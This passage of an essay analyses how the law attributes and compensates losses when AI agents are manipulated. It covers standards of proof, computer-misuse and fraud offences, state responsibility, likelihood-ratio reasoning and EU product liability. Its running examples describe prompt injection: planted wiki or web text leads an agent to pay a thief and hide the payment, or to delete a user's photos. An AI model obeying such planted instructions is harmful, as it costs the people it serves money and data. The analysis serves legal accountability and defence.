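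In the US, the Classified Information Procedures Act lets a judge approve a summary of classified material in place of the original if the defendant can still defend the case fairly. If no fair summary is possible and the government won't release the original, the judge can dismiss the charge. English law generally bars intercepted communications from court. In some English civil cases, the judge can hear secret evidence in a closed session, where a security-cleared lawyer represents the excluded party's interests but usually can't discuss the evidence with that party.

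Investigators who learn a name from a secret source therefore often have to prove the link again with evidence they can disclose. In the payment case, an intelligence agency might tell the police who controlled the VPN connection to the wiki. The police could then look for the same person in the bank's records or the domain registrar's payment files, and a witness from either organization could explain the records in open court.

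## How much proof each kind of proceeding requires

Once a court has admitted the run log, the replays and the wiki history, it has to decide whether together they prove enough. The standard of proof is how convincing the whole of the evidence must be before a court or other body makes a finding. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence falls short. Both vary between proceedings:

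| Proceeding | Standard | Who has to meet it | What they usually have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Whatever the provider's terms allow | The provider, by its own judgement | Abuse from that account |
| Dismissal | Varies by country; in England, a reasonable belief | The employer | That this person probably did it |
| Civil claim | More likely than not (US, England); the judge's conviction (Germany) | The claimant | What caused the loss, and why the defendant must pay |
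| Sanctions | A solid factual basis (EU); a reasonable decision (US) | The Council in the EU; in the US, the target must show that the decision was unreasonable | A person or organisation, and its part in the conduct |
| Criminal conviction | Beyond reasonable doubt | The prosecution | The person, the act and the intent |
| Claim against a state | For the gravest charges, fully conclusive evidence | The state that brings the claim | The act, who did it, and that state's control over them |

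Sanctions are hard to rank by how much proof they require, because the standard of proof can be lower than in a civil claim, but a government usually has to follow the attribution chain further.

### Account bans and dismissals

To ban an account, a provider only needs to link it to the abuse. OpenAI could ban the accounts behind the Russian and Iranian influence campaigns without knowing who was using them.

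An employer has to attribute the manipulation to a particular person. Under the English test in *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978), an employer who dismisses someone for misconduct needs an honest belief in their guilt, reasonable grounds for that belief and a reasonable investigation. The tribunal does not decide whether the employee did it. German law allows dismissal on strong suspicion if the employer has first tried to establish the facts and heard the employee's side. In most US states, an employer needs no reason at all, though some reasons, such as race, are unlawful.

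In the payment case, the company would probably fail the English test if it dismissed the purchasing employee because of the login record, without looking for phishing or asking where the employee was at 16:42.

### Civil claims and sanctions

In US and English civil cases, the claimant must normally show that each element of the claim is more likely true than not. Germany's Federal Court of Justice requires a higher degree of certainty, one that silences doubts in practice even if it can't exclude them completely.

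Which links a claimant has to prove depends on whom they sue. The company has to identify the thief to recover the 84,000 euros from them. If it sues the contractor over the 12 false invoices, it has to show instead that the invoices were false when delivered and led to the payment.

Sanctions freeze a person's assets and often ban them from travelling. If someone challenges their EU listing in court, the Council of the European Union has to support at least one of its reasons for the listing with a sufficiently solid factual basis. Yevgeny Shevchenko, whom the EU listed over the Pravda network, could demand that evidence in court. A US court mainly asks whether the government's decision was reasonable given the material it had, which may include classified reports that the target never sees.

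### Criminal conviction and the attacker's intent

Prosecutors have to prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt. In computer-misuse law, the elements include what the person knew and wanted:

- **Unauthorised access (England).** The person must have known that they had no permission. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, carelessness about this is not enough.
- **Unauthorised acts (England).** The person must also have intended to impair a computer or the reliability of its data, or have been reckless about doing so.
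- **Access to commit fraud (US).** The person must have knowingly used a computer without permission, or beyond it, and intended to defraud someone.
- **Damage (US).** The person must have knowingly sent a program, information or a command and intentionally caused damage without permission.

A thief who used the employee's stolen password had no permission, and the account number shows what the thief wanted. An employee who entered the false number on purpose is harder to charge with these offences, because the company had allowed them to edit the page. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't exceed their authorised access merely by using it for a bad purpose. Prosecutors would probably charge such an employee with fraud. An employee who believed a fraudster's email has no criminal intent.

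An attacker can plant an instruction on their own website for an AI system to read, without breaking into anything. Courts have rarely considered whether this is computer misuse, and fraud law may fit better. England's Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements made to a machine, even if no human reads them. Germany's computer-fraud offence covers using false data to influence a computer's output and so cause a financial loss.

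The wording of a planted text can help prove intent, especially if it tells the agent to hide the payment from the user. The intent that must be proved can also differ between charges in one case. If the Amazon Q hacker really made the wiper defective on purpose, that would help against a charge of intending to destroy data, but not against a charge of knowingly using Amazon's access token without permission.

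### When a state is responsible

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) set out its tests for proof and control in genocide cases, which differ greatly from cases about planted documents. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) in Bosnia's case against Serbia, the state that brings a claim must prove it. It needs "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity and for the link between the accused state and the people who acted.

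The International Court of Justice kept that standard on 19 November 2026, when it ruled against Myanmar in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2026). Trapp notes in *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* (2026) that this was the first time the court had held a state directly responsible for committing genocide. The lawyer Marko Milanovic writes in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the standard is in practice the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt.

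Milanovic also writes that the court was somewhat cautious about an outside fact-finding mission that had required only "reasonable grounds to believe", although it found the mission's methods rigorous. The court gave considerable weight to another outside body that had collected evidence to the criminal standard. A court would probably be similarly cautious about a security company's report that states its confidence level but not its standard of proof.

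The certainty required depends on how serious the allegation is, so the court might require less in a case about planted documents, though nobody knows how much less. No state seems to have brought a case about a cyberattack to the court, which can only hear cases against states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

The claimant also has to connect the attackers to the state. A state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as its army and intelligence services. If the officers indicted over Olympic Destroyer did what prosecutors allege, their membership of the GRU would establish that connection. For a private company or a hacking group, the ICJ applies the "effective control" test from *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The state must have instructed the attackers or controlled the particular operation, and general funding, training and equipment are not enough.

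The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, "overall control", which a state met if it supported an armed group and also helped to organise or plan its activities. The choice of test can decide a case. The International Court of Justice found that Serbia had given the Bosnian Serbs considerable military and financial support. Yet it held, by 13 votes to 2, that Serbia had not committed genocide, but by 12 votes to 3 that it had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica.

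The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented. He argued that overall control should be enough where a state and a group share an ethnicity and a criminal purpose. He also objected that the court demanded a very high standard of proof without shifting the burden, although Serbia had refused to disclose documents. His second objection would apply equally to cyberattacks, because the accused state usually holds any orders and payment records.

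Under the effective control test, proof that a Russian agency paid TigerWeb would not be enough to hold Russia responsible for the Pravda network's pages. The claimant would also have to prove that there was something like an instruction to publish them and that publishing them broke an international obligation, which is far from obvious for propaganda.

### Combining the evidence in the payment case

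A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an item of evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of finding the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the second is true. To combine items, an investigator multiplies:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Take the payment case before investigators found the fake login page and the video call. Forty people could edit the wiki page. Without evidence to distinguish them, the odds that the purchasing employee made the edit are 1 to 39. Suppose the login record is 100 times as likely if the employee made the edit as if someone else did. Suppose also that at 16:44 someone used the employee's chat account to tell a colleague that the supplier's bank details had changed, and that this message is 20 times as likely if the employee made the edit.

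| Evidence so far | Odds that the employee did it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Forty people could edit the page | 1 to 39 | 2.5% |
| Plus the login record (× 100) | 100 to 39 | 72% |
| Plus the chat message (× 20) | 2,000 to 39 | 98% |

The result depends on the starting odds. If 400 people could edit the page, the same two items would give only 83%.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the items are independent, meaning that once we know who made the edit, learning one item doesn't change the probability of the other. They are not independent here because the employee uses one password for both the wiki and the chat. Anyone who stole it to edit the page could send the message as easily as the employee. The message therefore adds almost no evidence beyond the login record, and the probability falls back to about 72%.

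Once investigators find the fake login page, the login record also becomes much weaker evidence, since a thief with the password would leave a similar one. If guilt now makes the record only twice as likely as innocence does, the odds of the employee's guilt are 2 to 39, and the probability falls from 98% to about 5%. Even that may be too high, because the starting odds left out thieves from outside the company.

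### Why courts do not apply a percentage

Nobody has measured how often someone other than the account holder edits a company wiki, so the ratio of 100 is a guess. In *People v. Collins* (1968), a prosecutor multiplied made-up probabilities for features of a robber and an accomplice, including a beard and a moustache, as if they were independent, and got odds of one in 12 million that another couple would match. California's Supreme Court overturned the conviction. In *R v Adams* (1996), England's Court of Appeal disapproved of asking jurors to combine all the evidence with a formula. Experts still give likelihood ratios for single items, such as DNA matches.

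A high probability of guilt can also rest on no evidence about the particular defendant. Suppose investigators know that 39 of 40 employees secretly altered payments but can't tell which one is innocent. Each employee is 97.5% likely to be guilty, but a court would not convict any of them on that figure alone.

Courts also don't usually multiply the probabilities of the separate elements of a claim. Suppose a civil claimant has to prove that the wiki page caused the payment, that a certain account changed the page, and that the defendant was using the account. If each is 70% likely and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is only 34%. But a court that considers each element separately could find all three proved. A claim can therefore succeed even though the full account is probably false, so investigators should report the least certain element as well as their overall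 conclusion.

The calculation is still useful because investigators have to state how much weight they give each item of evidence. It also shows that checking for a stolen password matters more than collecting another record from the same account.

### Compensation without naming the attacker

If investigators can trace the manipulated inputs only to an account, a victim may still be able to claim against the maker of the AI system. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An older product can come under it after a substantial modification, which may result from a software update or an AI system's continued learning.

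EU countries must write these rules into national law by the same date, and some are late. On 4 December, *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

Software, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud, counts as a product. An AI system's provider is its manufacturer. A deployer can also become a manufacturer, for example by substantially modifying a model outside the original manufacturer's control and then putting it into service. Information is not a product, so a planted web page isn't one. It is less clear whether poisoned training data could be a defective component, because the definition of a component includes any intangible item built into a product.

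A built-in lookup service that supplies tool outputs can be a component if the manufacturer agreed to include it. Merely making it technically possible to connect an outside service does not count as agreement, so the manufacturer may not be responsible for a service that the deployer connected.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a cybersecurity weakness can make it defective. The main dispute will probably be whether vulnerability to prompt injection does so. A manufacturer could argue that attacks sometimes succeed against every model, so nobody is entitled to expect immunity. A claimant could reply that a company shouldn't let a system it knows to be vulnerable delete files without confirmation. The defence for defects that nobody could have discovered is unlikely to help the manufacturer, because prompt injection is well known and the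 defence does not cover known defects that are hard to fix.

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but several presumptions make this easier:

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence that it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
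| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The second row includes products that lack logging equipment required by law. The last row is likely to matter most for AI, because the claimant doesn't have to explain how the system works internally. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

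To get evidence from the defendant, the claimant must first show that the claim is plausible. The defendant must then disclose what is relevant, necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. This duty covers only evidence the defendant has, so if one company sells an assistant and another hosts its model, a claimant who sues only the seller may struggle to get the host's logs. *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) points out that the Directive does not define what counts as a failure to disclose, so national courts will have to decide.

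Suppose a consumer's AI assistant reads a planted instruction and deletes family photos that have no backup. If the assistant's vulnerability was a defect, the unknown attacker's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The Directive gives the exploitation of a security weakness as an example of a third-party act that leaves liability unchanged. A court may still reduce the compensation if the consumer carelessly failed to install an update that would have prevented the loss.

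Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect was caused by software, or the lack of a safety update, within their control. The Directive attaches this exception to the defence for defects that arise later, although Product Law Perspective describes it as a limit on the defence for undiscoverable defects.

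These rules do not cover data used even partly for work. If the wiper in Amazon Q had run, most of the programmers who lost files could not have claimed for them under these rules.

### Contract and negligence in the payment case

The company can't use the Directive to recover its 84,000 euros. Only natural persons can get compensation for their own losses under it, and a purely financial loss doesn't qualify. A private person whose agent sent their savings to a thief couldn't recover them under the Directive either, because that loss is also purely financial. The US bank JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear such losses themselves, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports.

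The company therefore has to rely on contract or negligence. If the contractor promised accurate invoices, the company can claim for breach of contract without proving that anyone meant harm. Once the company proves the breach, German law presumes that the contractor was at fault unless the contractor shows otherwise. A claim against the agent's provider may be harder. The contract may cap the provider's liability, and the provider will argue that the agent did as the company asked when it followed the company's own wiki.

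A US contract claim also depends on the promises and limits in the agreement. To prove negligence, the company would have to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. Many states bar negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially between parties to a contract. Where a claim is possible, the defendant can be liable despite the attacker's crime if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. This is true even if nobody identifies the attacker.

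The defendant could also blame the company for protecting its wiki with only a password. Most US states would reduce the damages by the company's share of the fault.

US law also has strict liability for defective products, but it usually excludes purely financial losses too, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead. US claimants can demand more evidence from the other side than most European claimants can, but they have no general presumption for technically complex cases.

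Another EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped the company because it would have eased the burden of proof in negligence claims involving AI, including claims by companies. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said that the AI Act was enough.

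### Does easier compensation protect attackers?

Making it easier to claim against providers could weaken the incentive to find attackers. Once a manufacturer has compensated a consumer for lost photos, the consumer has little reason to pay for an investigation. The manufacturer can't reduce its liability by naming the attacker, and an investigation might produce evidence of a defect that the manufacturer would have to disclose. If manufacturers raise their prices to cover the claims, attackers face no greater risk than before.

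The reply is that most victims could never have found the attacker, because they lack the records and the skills. The provider has the logs and can fix the weakness. A provider that has paid a thousand claims also has more reason to pursue one attacker than any single victim did. It could sue under national law, although the Directive provides only for claims against other liable businesses. Police can still investigate the crime, regardless of who has paid the victim.

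The reply seems stronger for injured consumers, because an unknown or penniless attacker can't compensate them, but it is weaker on deterrence. Providers usually spend money on finding an attacker only if they expect to recover some of it or prevent further attacks, so governments may need to require them to preserve evidence and report serious attacks.

None of this changes the incentives in the payment case, because the company bears its own loss. It has reason to spend up to 84,000 euros to find the thief, but little reason to spend more unless it expects another attack.
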